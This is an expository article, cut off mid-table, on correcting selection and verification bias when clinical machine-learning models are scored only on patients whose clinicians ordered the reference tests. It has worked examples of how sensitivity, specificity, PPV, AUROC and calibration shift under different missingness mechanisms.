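# Correcting selection bias in clinical machine-learning evaluation when tests are ordered only for some patients

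## How clinical prediction models are scored and which patients are left out

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses information about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has, or will develop, some condition. Before a hospital relies on such a model, someone has to measure how often it is right by comparing its predictions with the truth for many people. The truth usually comes from medical records, which hold test results only for patients whom a clinician decided to test. The group used to score the model may therefore differ from the patients it will be used for. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have encountered it more recently.

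A model can sometimes be scored on only a small fraction of the patients it is meant for. In *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography*, Jethani, Puli and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network from NYU Langone Health meant to find undiagnosed diabetes in adult outpatients generally. It uses age, sex, race, ethnicity, body mass index and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. Checking a prediction required both an ECG and an HbA1c test, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months. Among 2,479,891 visits, one chosen at random per patient, clinicians had obtained both tests at 24,899, or 1.0%.

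The 1.0% of patients who had both tests differed systematically from the rest. Records of high blood sugar were more than twice as common among them (15.4% against 6.8%), as were complaints of chest pain (5.1% against 1.0%), and their median body mass index was higher (27.7 against 26.1). But heart failure was equally common in both groups (2.2%), and cardiovascular disease as a whole was slightly rarer among the patients with both tests. It is hard to tell from these differences whether the model would perform better or worse on the other 99%.

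### What goes into an evaluation

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's database of patient demographics, vital signs, diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory results. A potassium level, for example, is in the record because a doctor ordered the test, not because anyone designed the database as a research sample.

Developers usually score a new model by retrospective evaluation. They leave some past patients out of the training data, run the trained model on the information available about those patients at the time (the input), and compare its output with what the patients turned out to have (the label). *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from 2024, lists several sources of labels: experts' readings of images, proxies such as the cost of care standing in for the need for care, and instrument measurements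 such as a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) used to diagnose a heart attack.

In the New York study, the label for diabetes came from a reference test, the test whose result settles whether the patient has the condition. An HbA1c of 6.5% or more counted as diabetes. Treating the result as settled is partly a convention. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that a reference test ideally classifies everyone without error, but actual ones can fall short. The concern here is patients who have no reference test result, which is a separate problem from errors in the test.

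The target population is all the patients on whom the hospital intends to use the model, tested or not. Tested patients are those whose clinicians ordered the tests required for the evaluation. A model's true performance can differ between target populations. Jethani and colleagues considered both all outpatients and the narrower group of outpatients who already had an ECG, for whom a hospital could run the model automatically at no extra trouble to the patient. Even in the narrower group, 95,629 of the 112,580 patients with no history of diabetes had no HbA1c test.

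Clinicians often have good reasons for leaving a patient untested, and de Groot and colleagues collected several from published studies. When doctors use a PET scan to look for the spread of oesophageal cancer, they can biopsy only the bright spots, because a clean scan shows no site to biopsy. Angiography of the lungs can confirm a clot, but it is invasive and carries a risk of serious complications, so doctors now consider it unethical in low-risk patients. In other cases the reason is unknown, as in a prostate cancer study of 1,000 men where 54 of the 145 who met the criterion for ultrasound and biopsy never had them.

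### The performance measures

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), a review of the statistics of incomplete testing, uses a hypothetical screening test that is useful for defining terms. A thousand people take the test, and a reference test gives the true answer for all of them.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Screening test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
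| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the population with the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 80 of 170, or 47%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the condition, 810 of 830, or 98%.

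PPV changes with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 people in the thousand had the condition, the test would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy people, and PPV would drop to about 7%.

A prediction model typically gives a risk between 0 and 1 rather than the screening test's yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more patients with the condition, but also more without it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.

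For example, a model might predict risks of 0.7 and 0.2 for two patients with the condition, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three without it. There are six ways to pair a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't. The model ranks the patient at 0.7 above all three patients without the condition, and the patient at 0.2 above only the one at 0.1. It therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

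The precision-recall curve plots PPV, which machine-learning researchers call precision, against sensitivity, which they call recall. A common way to compute the area under it is to go down the list from highest risk to lowest and average the precision at each patient who has the condition. In the five-patient example, the precision is 1 out of 1 at the first sick patient and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the area is their average, 0.75. Random ordering of a large population gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the prevalence, but a precision-recall area roughly equal to the prevalence. An area of 0.30 is therefore well above chance if 2% of patients have the condition, but below chance if half do.

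Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and the two areas measure discrimination, the ability to separate patients with the condition from patients without it. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model assigns a risk of about 10% to 200 patients, roughly 20 of them should have the condition. If 40 do, the model underestimates risk in that range. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, halving every predicted risk does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same, but a model that was well calibrated would now underestimate risk.

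### Notation

Four letters are enough to state the problem.

- *X* stands for the model's inputs.
- *Y* is the label: 1 if the reference test shows the condition, 0 if it does not.
- *Z* is recorded information that may influence whether clinicians order the tests, such as symptoms, earlier diagnoses, past results and current drugs.
- *M* is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one.

*X* and *Z* can overlap. In the New York study age belongs to both, since the network uses it and doctors presumably do too.

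The data missing when *M* = 0 vary by application. Clinicians also order ECGs, so an untested patient in the New York study may lack *X*, *Y* or both. Models that predict one laboratory result from the rest of the record are simpler. The models in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) were trained on Stanford records to predict whether a hematocrit, troponin or sodium test would come back abnormal, using prior diagnoses, orders and results. A hospital could compute these inputs for any patient with a record, so only the label depends on whether the test was ordered.

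Now write *f*(*X*) for the predicted risk, and let *s* be whatever score a single patient contributes, for instance 1 if the model classifies that patient correctly and 0 if it does not. The average score over the target population splits into two parts:

$$E[s] = P(M=1)\,E[s \mid M=1] + P(M=0)\,E[s \mid M=0]$$

An ordinary retrospective evaluation estimates *E*[*s* | *M* = 1], the average among tested patients, and reports it as if it were *E*[*s*], the average among all patients. With the New York figures, *P*(*M* = 1) is 0.01, so 99% of patients have no test result to score the model against. If a model classified 90% of the tested patients correctly, its accuracy among all patients could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. Ruling out even the implausible extremes requires an assumption about how untested patients resemble tested ones. The AUROC has the same problem, although it compares pairs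 of patients and so doesn't split as neatly into tested and untested parts.

### Names for the problem

In medicine, the oldest name for this problem is work-up bias. The HTA Glossary, written for people who assess health technologies, defines it as the bias that arises when the result of the test under study influences whether a patient goes on to the reference test. Alonzo traces work-up bias to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein on the ways that studies of diagnostic tests go wrong. The paper also described what later authors called the spectrum effect, in which a study enrols too narrow a range of sick and healthy people.

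Colin Begg and Robert Greenes called it verification bias in a 1983 paper that also proposed a correction, and the glossary treats the two names as synonyms. It typically arises in studies where every participant takes the new test but only some have their disease status verified. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart during exercise or under a drug that mimics it. Only 78 then had an angiogram, which can confirm narrowed coronary arteries. They made up 62.5% of the patients with a positive echocardiogram and 6.9% of those with a negative one.

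De Groot and colleagues call this partial verification. They distinguish it from differential verification, in which investigators use a second, usually weaker, reference test on patients who don't receive the preferred one, then pool the results. For suspected appendicitis, for example, investigators might examine the removed appendix under a microscope in some patients and wait to see whether the others recover. Every patient then has a label, but its meaning depends on which reference test was used.

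Machine-learning researchers came to this problem through court decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their leading example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant, and only a released defendant can fail to turn up for trial, so the outcomes available for evaluating an algorithm depend on judges' past decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) makes the general point that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new tool is meant to improve.

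An untested patient still has a blood sugar level, which a blood draw that day would have revealed. Missing outcomes in bail decisions go by the same name but are different, because a jailed defendant cannot miss the court date and so the outcome under release never occurs.

Corbin and colleagues used the term label selection for any situation in which patients with known labels make up only part of the population on which the model will run. Their first example is a model that predicts death within a year. If a patient never returns to the hospital and nobody links the records to a death register, the label is missing even though no clinician declined to order a test. When selection depends only on the model's inputs, it is also a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between two populations while the relation between inputs and label stays the same.

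These literatures have begun to merge. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) cite the medical and machine-learning papers as accounts of closely related problems. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The definitive label requires an invasive angiogram, so it exists only for patients whom doctors sent for one. They argue that developers should evaluate a model on the population it is intended for, which often includes patients who were not tested.

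One difference between the traditions does affect how a correction works. In the classic diagnostic study, doctors see the result of the new test and act on it, so the result directly affects which patients are verified. A model built in 2022 and scored on records from 2015 cannot have influenced which tests doctors ordered in 2015. Its predictions are correlated with testing only because *X* is related to the doctors' reasons for ordering, which is why *Z* is a separate variable. Once a hospital starts using the model, its predictions can affect testing directly. Corbin and colleagues consider an alert that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test whenever the model is confident of the result. If doctors follow the advice, labels will be missing for the patients about whom the model was most certain.

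## Why the absence of a test is informative

A test result appears in a hospital's database only if the patient sees a clinician, the clinician orders the test, and the laboratory sends the result to that hospital. Each step is more likely for some patients than for others, often for reasons connected with the disease being tested for. Statisticians call missing results informative when their absence is related to the patient's condition or risk.

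### How a result gets into the record

Doctors often order an HbA1c test because a patient has symptoms typical of diabetes, such as thirst and frequent urination, so people with the disease are tested more often than people without it. Risk factors such as a high body mass index have the same effect in patients who feel well. Guidelines base testing rules on some of these risk factors. For instance, the American Diabetes Association publishes a questionnaire that covers family history and body mass index, and recommends follow-up testing for anyone who scores 5 or more.

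Sick patients can also go untested because they have poor access to care. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, point out that the United States has no universal healthcare, so insurance coverage and people's readiness to seek care influence who appears in a hospital's records. Someone who has put off seeing a doctor for ten years may well have untreated diabetes and no HbA1c result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, cite dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from treatment centres had less screening and worse outcomes.

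Habit and office routine also affect whether a patient is tested. Agniel and colleagues list influences such as the time a clinician needs to enter an order and whether the laboratory runs a test in the evening. Money is another influence, as when payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. These influences have little to do with any one patient's health, but clinics with different routines often serve different neighbourhoods and age groups, so routine can still be linked to disease.

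Even when a test is done, its result can be missing from the database being used. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) note in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that patients may go to several institutions, so one site's data can lack critical events. A blank HbA1c field could mean that the doctor thought diabetes unlikely, that the patient did not attend, or that another hospital has the result.

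### Evidence that orders carry information

Agniel and colleagues measured how well the mere existence of an order for a laboratory test predicts three-year survival. They studied 272 common tests in 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), the odds of dying differed between patients with and without an order, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order had higher odds of dying for 211 tests and lower odds for 22. The 22 included cholesterol measurements and the prostate-specific antigen test, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. So whether an order marks a sicker or a healthier patient depends on why doctors usually order that test.

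The worked example is the white blood cell count. About a third of the patients had this test, and their odds of dying were 1.45 times those of the other patients after the same adjustment. The hour of the test also mattered, since doctors mostly see sick people in the middle of the night. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than the result did.

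This is strong evidence that test ordering depends on how sick a patient is in general, but someone evaluating a diabetes model needs to know whether it depends on blood sugar. The predictions also used only demographics and one type of test. A fuller record would explain part of the association, just as whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival.

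Sicker patients also have more data in general. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). Anaesthetists grade patients' overall physical health from 1 (healthiest) upwards, and patients in grade 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in grade 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of results will therefore keep too many sick ones.

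The New York diabetes study allows a comparison closer to this problem. Besides the differences already mentioned, Jethani and colleagues reported several others between visits with both an ECG and an HbA1c and visits missing at least one. The last row of the table comes from subtracting their counts of patients with a known smoking status from the totals.

| In the record | Both tests | At least one missing |
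|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Shortness of breath | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Frequent urination (polyuria) | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| High blood sugar | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Family history of diabetes | 27.8% | 19.1% |
| Heart failure | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Smoking status missing | 5.1% | 22.6% |

The largest ratios are for symptoms at the visit. Chest pain, a reason to order an ECG, and frequent urination, a reason to order an HbA1c, were each about five times as common among patients who had both tests. Long-standing heart trouble made almost no difference, so the tested patients were not simply the sicker ones.

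The smoking row is a reason for some caution about the others, because untested patients' records have more gaps, which could account for part of the difference in diagnoses. The table also covers only one visit per patient. Across all visits, the database had usable pairs of tests for 200,985 patients, or about 8% rather than 1.0%, so some of the "untested" patients in the table had the tests on another day.

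### Three missingness mechanisms

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing. As before, *M* is 1 for a tested patient, *X* is the model's inputs, *Y* is the label, and *Z* is the recorded information that may influence whether the test is ordered.

Results are missing completely at random when testing has nothing to do with the patient:

$$P(M=1 \mid X,Y,Z) = P(M=1)$$

If a porter drops a tray of blood tubes, a few arbitrary patients lose their results, and the remaining patients are a smaller but still fair sample.

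Results are missing at random given the record when testing depends on recorded information and on nothing else that is related to the missing values:

$$P(M=1 \mid X,Y,Z) = P(M=1 \mid Z)$$

Suppose the record system reminds doctors to order an HbA1c test for patients over 45 with a high body mass index, and doctors order it when they have time. The tested patients will be older and heavier than the rest. But among patients of the same age and body mass index, blood sugar is distributed the same way whether or not they were tested, so tested patients can represent similar untested patients.

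Results are missing not at random when the chance of being tested depends on what the result would be, even among patients with the same *Z*. For example, a woman borrows her husband's glucose meter, sees high readings and tells her doctor, who orders an HbA1c without writing down why. If this happens often enough, tested patients will have higher blood sugar than untested patients whose records look identical.

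Real orders can be hard to classify, such as an HbA1c that a doctor ordered because the patient looked unwell. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical records and 100 of them have diabetes. Half of the patients with diabetes look unwell, as do 20% of the others. The doctor tests 80% of the patients who look unwell and 10% of those who don't. The doctor therefore tests 45 of the 100 patients with diabetes and 216 of the 900 without it. As a result, 17% of the 261 tested patients have diabetes, compared with 7% of the 739 untested patients.

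Schubert and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write this kind of calculation for patients with the same ECG, and it works equally well for patients with the same record. Let *a* be the probability of testing for a patient who has the disease and *b* the probability for one who does not. Then

$$\text{odds of disease if tested} = \text{overall odds} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

$$\text{odds of disease if untested} = \text{overall odds} \times \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

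Here *a* is 0.45 and *b* is 0.24. When *a* is larger than *b*, an untested patient is less likely to have the disease than we would estimate from the record alone. When they are equal, the missing test carries no information about the disease.

Now suppose the doctor types "looks unwell" into the record whenever it applies. The note appears for 230 patients, of whom 50 (22%) have diabetes. The doctor tests 184 of the 230, and 40 of those (again 22%) have diabetes. Among the 770 patients without the note, 6.5% of both the tested and the untested have diabetes. The patients and the orders are the same as before, but the results are now missing at random because the record contains the doctor's reason.

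An unrecorded reason for testing does no harm if it is unrelated to the missing result. If patients looked unwell only because of a cold, and colds were equally common in people with and without diabetes, *a* and *b* would be equal and the results would still be missing at random. Whether results are missing at random therefore depends on which variables the analyst has, as well as on what doctors do. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* that when selection depends on information outside the model's inputs, an analyst cannot reliably link inputs to outcomes without obtaining that information.

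Researchers cannot tell which mechanism is at work from the tested patients' data alone, because they would need the missing values to do so. Jethani and colleagues assumed that test results were missing at random given several dozen recorded variables, including frequent urination, weight loss and chest pain, but acknowledged that recording errors and unrecorded information could make this assumption false.

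### Missing labels, missing inputs, or both

The assumptions an analyst has to make also depend on which data are missing for untested patients. When only the label *Y* is missing, as with the Stanford models of laboratory results, *X* is available for all patients, so the analyst can use both *X* and *Z* to explain who was tested. The analyst then needs to assume only that *Y* is unrelated to testing among patients with the same *X* and *Z*.

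In the opposite case, the hospital knows every patient's outcome, but clinicians measure one of the model's inputs selectively. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) gives the Kidney Failure Risk Equation as an example. One version predicts kidney failure from age, sex and a routine blood measure of kidney function. Another adds the amount of albumin in the urine, which doctors often check only when they have a reason to, so only some of the intended patients have the inputs this version needs.

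Delord's worked example is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In a public dataset of 11,362 intensive care stays, clinicians measured lactate within the first day in 50.6% of stays. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% in that group and 10.3% in the rest. Despite this difference, a model built on the measured patients could still be accurate for the others if clinicians decided whom to measure using only inputs the model already has, such as heart rate and level of consciousness. The measured patients would then be sicker as a group, but patients with the same inputs would have the same risk whether or not their lactate was measured.

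Tested and untested patients with the same model inputs differ in risk when clinicians also order tests because of signs of disease that the model lacks. In the intensive care data, 78.1% of the patients with a lactate result were on a ventilator, against 44.1% of the others. Delord fitted a model without lactate or ventilation to the patients with a lactate result and applied it to those without one. It predicted that 12.3% of the untested patients would die in hospital, and 10.3% did, a difference of 1.95 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17).

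A common remedy is imputation, which fills in each missing lactate value with an estimate based on the model's other inputs. But the rule for estimating comes from patients whose condition had worried a clinician, so it tends to give unmeasured patients values that are too high. Delord proved that a model with lactate imputed this way keeps the full error of the model without lactate. In the intensive care data, the error after imputation was 2.00 points. In simulations, selection through the model's own inputs caused no error, while selection through signs outside those inputs caused an error of about five points.

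When only an input is missing, the outcomes of unmeasured patients are still known, so an analyst can measure the error directly and recalibrate predictions separately for patients with and without the input. Neither is possible when the label is missing. The target population also depends on how the model will be used. If a hospital plans to run it only where clinicians have already measured lactate, the other patients don't belong in the evaluation.

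When the inputs *X* and the label *Y* can both be missing, as in the New York study, the analyst has to assume that *X* and *Y* together are unrelated to testing among patients with the same *Z*, and cannot use the ECG to help explain who was tested. Among the outpatients who already had an ECG, only the label could be missing, so Jethani and colleagues built a separate model of who went on to have an HbA1c test.

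### Undertesting that differs between groups

Doctors may also test one group of patients less than another that is just as likely to be ill. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a lower rate at the same level of risk. A younger group might have fewer tests only because it is healthier, which would be disparate censorship without undertesting. Equal rates can also hide undertesting if one group is at higher risk and should have had more tests.

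Some developers of clinical models label every untested patient as healthy, a common practice in sepsis prediction. Undertesting then produces wrong labels, because sick patients who weren't tested enter the data as negatives. A model trained on those labels may underestimate risk in the undertested group, and if doctors follow its advice, they will test that group even less.

Chang and colleagues simulated two equally large groups with ten measured characteristics. Patients counted as sick above a fixed level of a risk score, so a perfect model was possible. The researchers then raised the score at which patients in one group got a test, trained a model on the resulting labels, and checked it against the truth. The effect depended on how the groups differed:

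- If the groups had the same characteristics and the same disease patterns, theory predicted no gap in performance between them, even with undertesting. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so the wrong labels affect both equally.
- If one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group produced a growing gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group produced a gap in AUROC of at most 0.01, since that group had fewer cases to miss.
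- If the disease showed itself differently in the two groups, gaps could appear even when the threshold for testing was the same, because doctors were looking for the signs typical of one group. In one version with strongly different signs, AUROC was 0.98 in one group and 0.81 in the other. It fell to 0.70 in the second group when the researchers also raised that group's threshold.

The third case resembles real conditions such as heart attacks, which can present differently in women and men. But the simulation assumed that doctors use sharp cut-offs to decide whom to test, and the researchers were unsure how far their assumptions hold in practice.

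They also compared real testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used public dataset from a Boston hospital, across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to have a blood count, a metabolic panel, a blood culture and several other tests. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it established that testing rates differed (disparate censorship) but not that Black patients were tested less than equally ill White patients (undertesting).

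*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) later carried out much of that adjustment by matching Black and White emergency visits on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). The visits were to the same Boston hospital and to the University of Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count before matching, compared with 63.0% and 61.3% after matching. Small gaps also remained for metabolic panels and blood cultures. For troponin, Black patients were tested more often than White patients (19.3% compared with 17.2%). Michigan's results were similar.

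Most of the original gap in blood count testing was therefore associated with differences in age, complaint and urgency. The remaining gap is small but consistent across two hospitals, and its direction depends on the test. It does not prove undertesting, because two people with the same complaint and triage score can differ in risk. Nurses might also score the same problem differently by race, but matching without the triage score gave similar results.

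Other researchers have changed how models learn from such data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a training method for disparate censorship and evaluates it on simulated data and on sepsis. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses outside knowledge, including the disease's overall prevalence. Its model of cancer testing recovered known public health policies and identified cases where doctors could have allocated tests better.

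### Different case mix and errors in the reference test

Kundu and colleagues list selection, differences between populations and misclassified disease as separate sources of bias in health records. Several can act at once, and none shrinks as the dataset grows.

Case mix is the range of patients a hospital sees. A model might do worse at a specialist heart centre than at a community clinic even if both tested everyone, because their patients differ. A difference in case mix is between two separate populations, whereas selective testing picks out part of the target population. Delord points out that a model developed on selected patients may fail in its own target population and still work well elsewhere, provided the other site selects patients the same way. Good results from tested patients at a second hospital are therefore weak evidence about untested patients at either one.

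Errors in the reference test affect patients who do have a result. If an HbA1c misses someone's diabetes, the label is wrong, and finding out why doctors ordered the test will not correct it. Chang and colleagues could treat a false negative and a missing test alike only because their setup recorded both as the absence of disease.

Using a recorded diagnosis as the label mixes the two problems, since a patient may lack one because nobody tested them or because nobody wrote the diagnosis down. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares recorded diagnoses with measured HbA1c. Among people with no diabetes diagnosis, 2.6% of non-white participants had an HbA1c in the diabetic range, against 0.7% of white participants. Training a model on the measured values instead of the diagnoses raised the share of these undiagnosed cases it found among non-white participants from 32% to 89%. It did so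 by selecting 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, up from 26%, and only about 3% of those selected had the condition.

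## How selective testing distorts each performance measure

Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate a model that predicts a disease, using 10,000 patients. Medical records show that 2,000 patients have a risk factor for the disease. Of these, 20% have the disease, and doctors test half of the group. Of the other 8,000, 2.5% have the disease, and doctors test 5% of the group. Within each group, the choice of whom to test is unrelated to the disease or to the model's prediction, so the results are missing at random given the record.

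The model's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.6 among patients with the risk factor, compared with 0.5 and 0.9 among the others. A model that gives higher risks to people with the risk factor often shows this pattern, because it flags more of them whether or not they are sick.

If every patient had a test result, the hospital would see this:

| All patients | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, cleared | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Total |
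|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | 360 | 40 | 640 | 960 | 2,000 |
| No risk factor | 100 | 100 | 780 | 7,020 | 8,000 |
| Total | 460 | 140 | 1,420 | 7,980 | 10,000 |

It actually sees half of the first row and a twentieth of the second:

| Tested patients | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, cleared | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | 180 | 20 | 320 | 480 | 1,000 |
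| No risk factor | 5 | 5 | 39 | 351 | 400 |
| Total | 185 | 25 | 359 | 831 | 1,400 |

The totals give quite different pictures of the same model:

| Measure | All patients | Tested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| Specificity | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| PPV | 24.5% | 34.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy (share classified correctly) | 84.4% | 72.6% |

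Within each group, the model does equally well on tested and untested patients. The measures differ because the groups contribute in different proportions. Sensitivity is an average over patients with the disease, and the risk factor is present in 400 of all 600 such patients (67%) but in 200 of the 210 who had a test (95%):

$$\text{all: } 0.9 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.333 = 0.767$$

$$\text{tested: } 0.9 \times 0.952 + 0.5 \times 0.048 = 0.881$$

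Specificity, by contrast, falls because healthy patients with the risk factor, whom the model often flags by mistake, are 17% of all healthy patients but 67% of healthy patients with a test. PPV rises because a flagged patient with the risk factor has a 36% chance of disease, compared with 11% for a flagged patient without it. Since the risk factor is in the record, weighting can correct all of these distortions.

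### When each measure stays correct

Whether selective testing changes a measure depends on what determines who is tested. Chauhan and colleagues describe four cases, taken from Bianca Zadrozny. Selection can depend only on the model's inputs, only on the label, on both, or on neither. If it depends on neither, every measure stays correct but is less certain because the sample is smaller.

Now suppose testing depends only on the label. Doctors test patients who have the disease with probability *a* and patients who don't with probability *b*, whatever their other characteristics. By Bayes' rule, the inputs of tested patients with a given label are then distributed like those of all patients with that label:

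$$P(X \mid Y, M=1) = P(X \mid Y)\,\frac{P(M=1 \mid X,Y)}{P(M=1 \mid Y)} = P(X \mid Y)$$

Sensitivity uses only patients with the disease, and specificity uses only patients without it, so both stay correct at every threshold. The AUROC, which compares a random patient with the disease to a random patient without it, also stays correct.

Selective testing distorts PPV and calibration because both depend on how common the disease is among patients with a given prediction. As in the earlier example of patients who looked unwell, it multiplies the odds of disease among tested patients by *a*/*b*. If doctors test 50% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without it, then among tested patients with a true risk of 10%, about 18% will have the disease. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore seem to underestimate risk. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists accuracy,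 negative predictive value and F1 (a combination of PPV and sensitivity) among the other measures that change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity are fixed. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not change.

The result is reversed if testing depends only on the model's inputs. Patients with the same inputs then have the same risk whether or not they had a test:

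$$P(Y \mid X, M=1) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Calibration therefore stays correct, and Delord points out that this is true however strongly the inputs influence testing. But discrimination can rise or fall, because it depends on the mix of patients. Even a perfect estimate of risk will barely separate the sick from the healthy if doctors test only patients whose risk is between 40% and 60%, but the same estimate will separate them very well if doctors test only patients whose risk is near 0% or 100%.

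van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proved both rules for models that move between clinics with different patients. The proof for calibration assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated to begin with. Suppose instead that a model overestimates risk in old patients and is right about young ones. Testing mostly old patients will make its average calibration error look worse than it is.

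The 10,000-patient example illustrates the second rule if the model reports risks as well as flags. Suppose the risk factor is one of the model's inputs, and the model gives each of the four combinations of risk factor and flag its true risk: 36%, 11%, 4% and 1.4%. These risks are the same in the tested patients, so calibration is correctly measured as perfect. The AUROC, however, is 0.84 in all patients and 0.81 in the tested patients.

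Now suppose the risk factor is in the record but not among the model's inputs, and the model reports only two risks, 24.5% for flagged patients and 1.7% for the others. Both are correct on average across all 10,000 patients. Among the tested patients, however, 34.0% of those flagged and 2.9% of the others have the disease, so the model seems to underestimate risk. Doctors ordered the same tests in both versions, but the calibration estimate was wrong only in the second, where their reason for testing was related to the disease and missing from the model. In that situation, any of these measures may be wrong.

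In the classic diagnostic study, verification depends only on the yes-or-no result of the new test. Alonzo works this out for the hypothetical screening test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If doctors verify all 170 people with a positive result and 10% of the 830 with a negative one, they find all 80 cases among the positives but only 2 of the 20 among the negatives. Sensitivity then appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, and specificity appears to drop to 47%. PPV and negative predictive value stay at 47% and 98%, because each is calculated within one result. If doctors instead respond to the size of a predicted risk, PPV can change too. Patients just over a threshold are less likely to be sick than patients far above it, so PPV changes when doctors test a larger share of one group than the other.

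Testing that depends purely on the label is probably rare. Doctors don't know the label when they order a test, and the signs they respond to are usually clearer in severe disease, which may also be easier for a model to detect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Those comparisons were between studies with different patients, so they don't isolate the effect of test ordering, but they are a reason not to assume that a model's sensitivity and specificity are fixed.

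van Amsterdam looked for the predicted pattern in published validations of heart disease models. The change in AUROC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for models that predict future events, whose inputs are often causes of the outcome, as for diagnostic models, whose inputs are often effects of the disease. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models.

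### Five simulated scenarios

Corbin and colleagues used a simulation to examine how selective testing affects each measure when every patient's true label is known. They generated 10,000 patients with two inputs and set the probability of the condition as a smooth function of those inputs. They used the same function as the model, so it was perfectly calibrated. It still made mistakes because chance determined which patients at a given risk had the condition.

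They then hid some of the labels in five ways. In the first scenario, a random half of the patients had visible labels. In the second, labels were more likely to be visible for hard cases, meaning patients with a predicted risk near 50%. In the third, they were more likely to be visible for easy cases, whose predicted risk was far from 50%. In the fourth, every patient without the condition had a visible label but only half of those with it did, and in the fifth the two groups were swapped.

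| Measure | Actual | Random half | Hard cases favoured | Easy cases favoured | Negatives favoured | Positives favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
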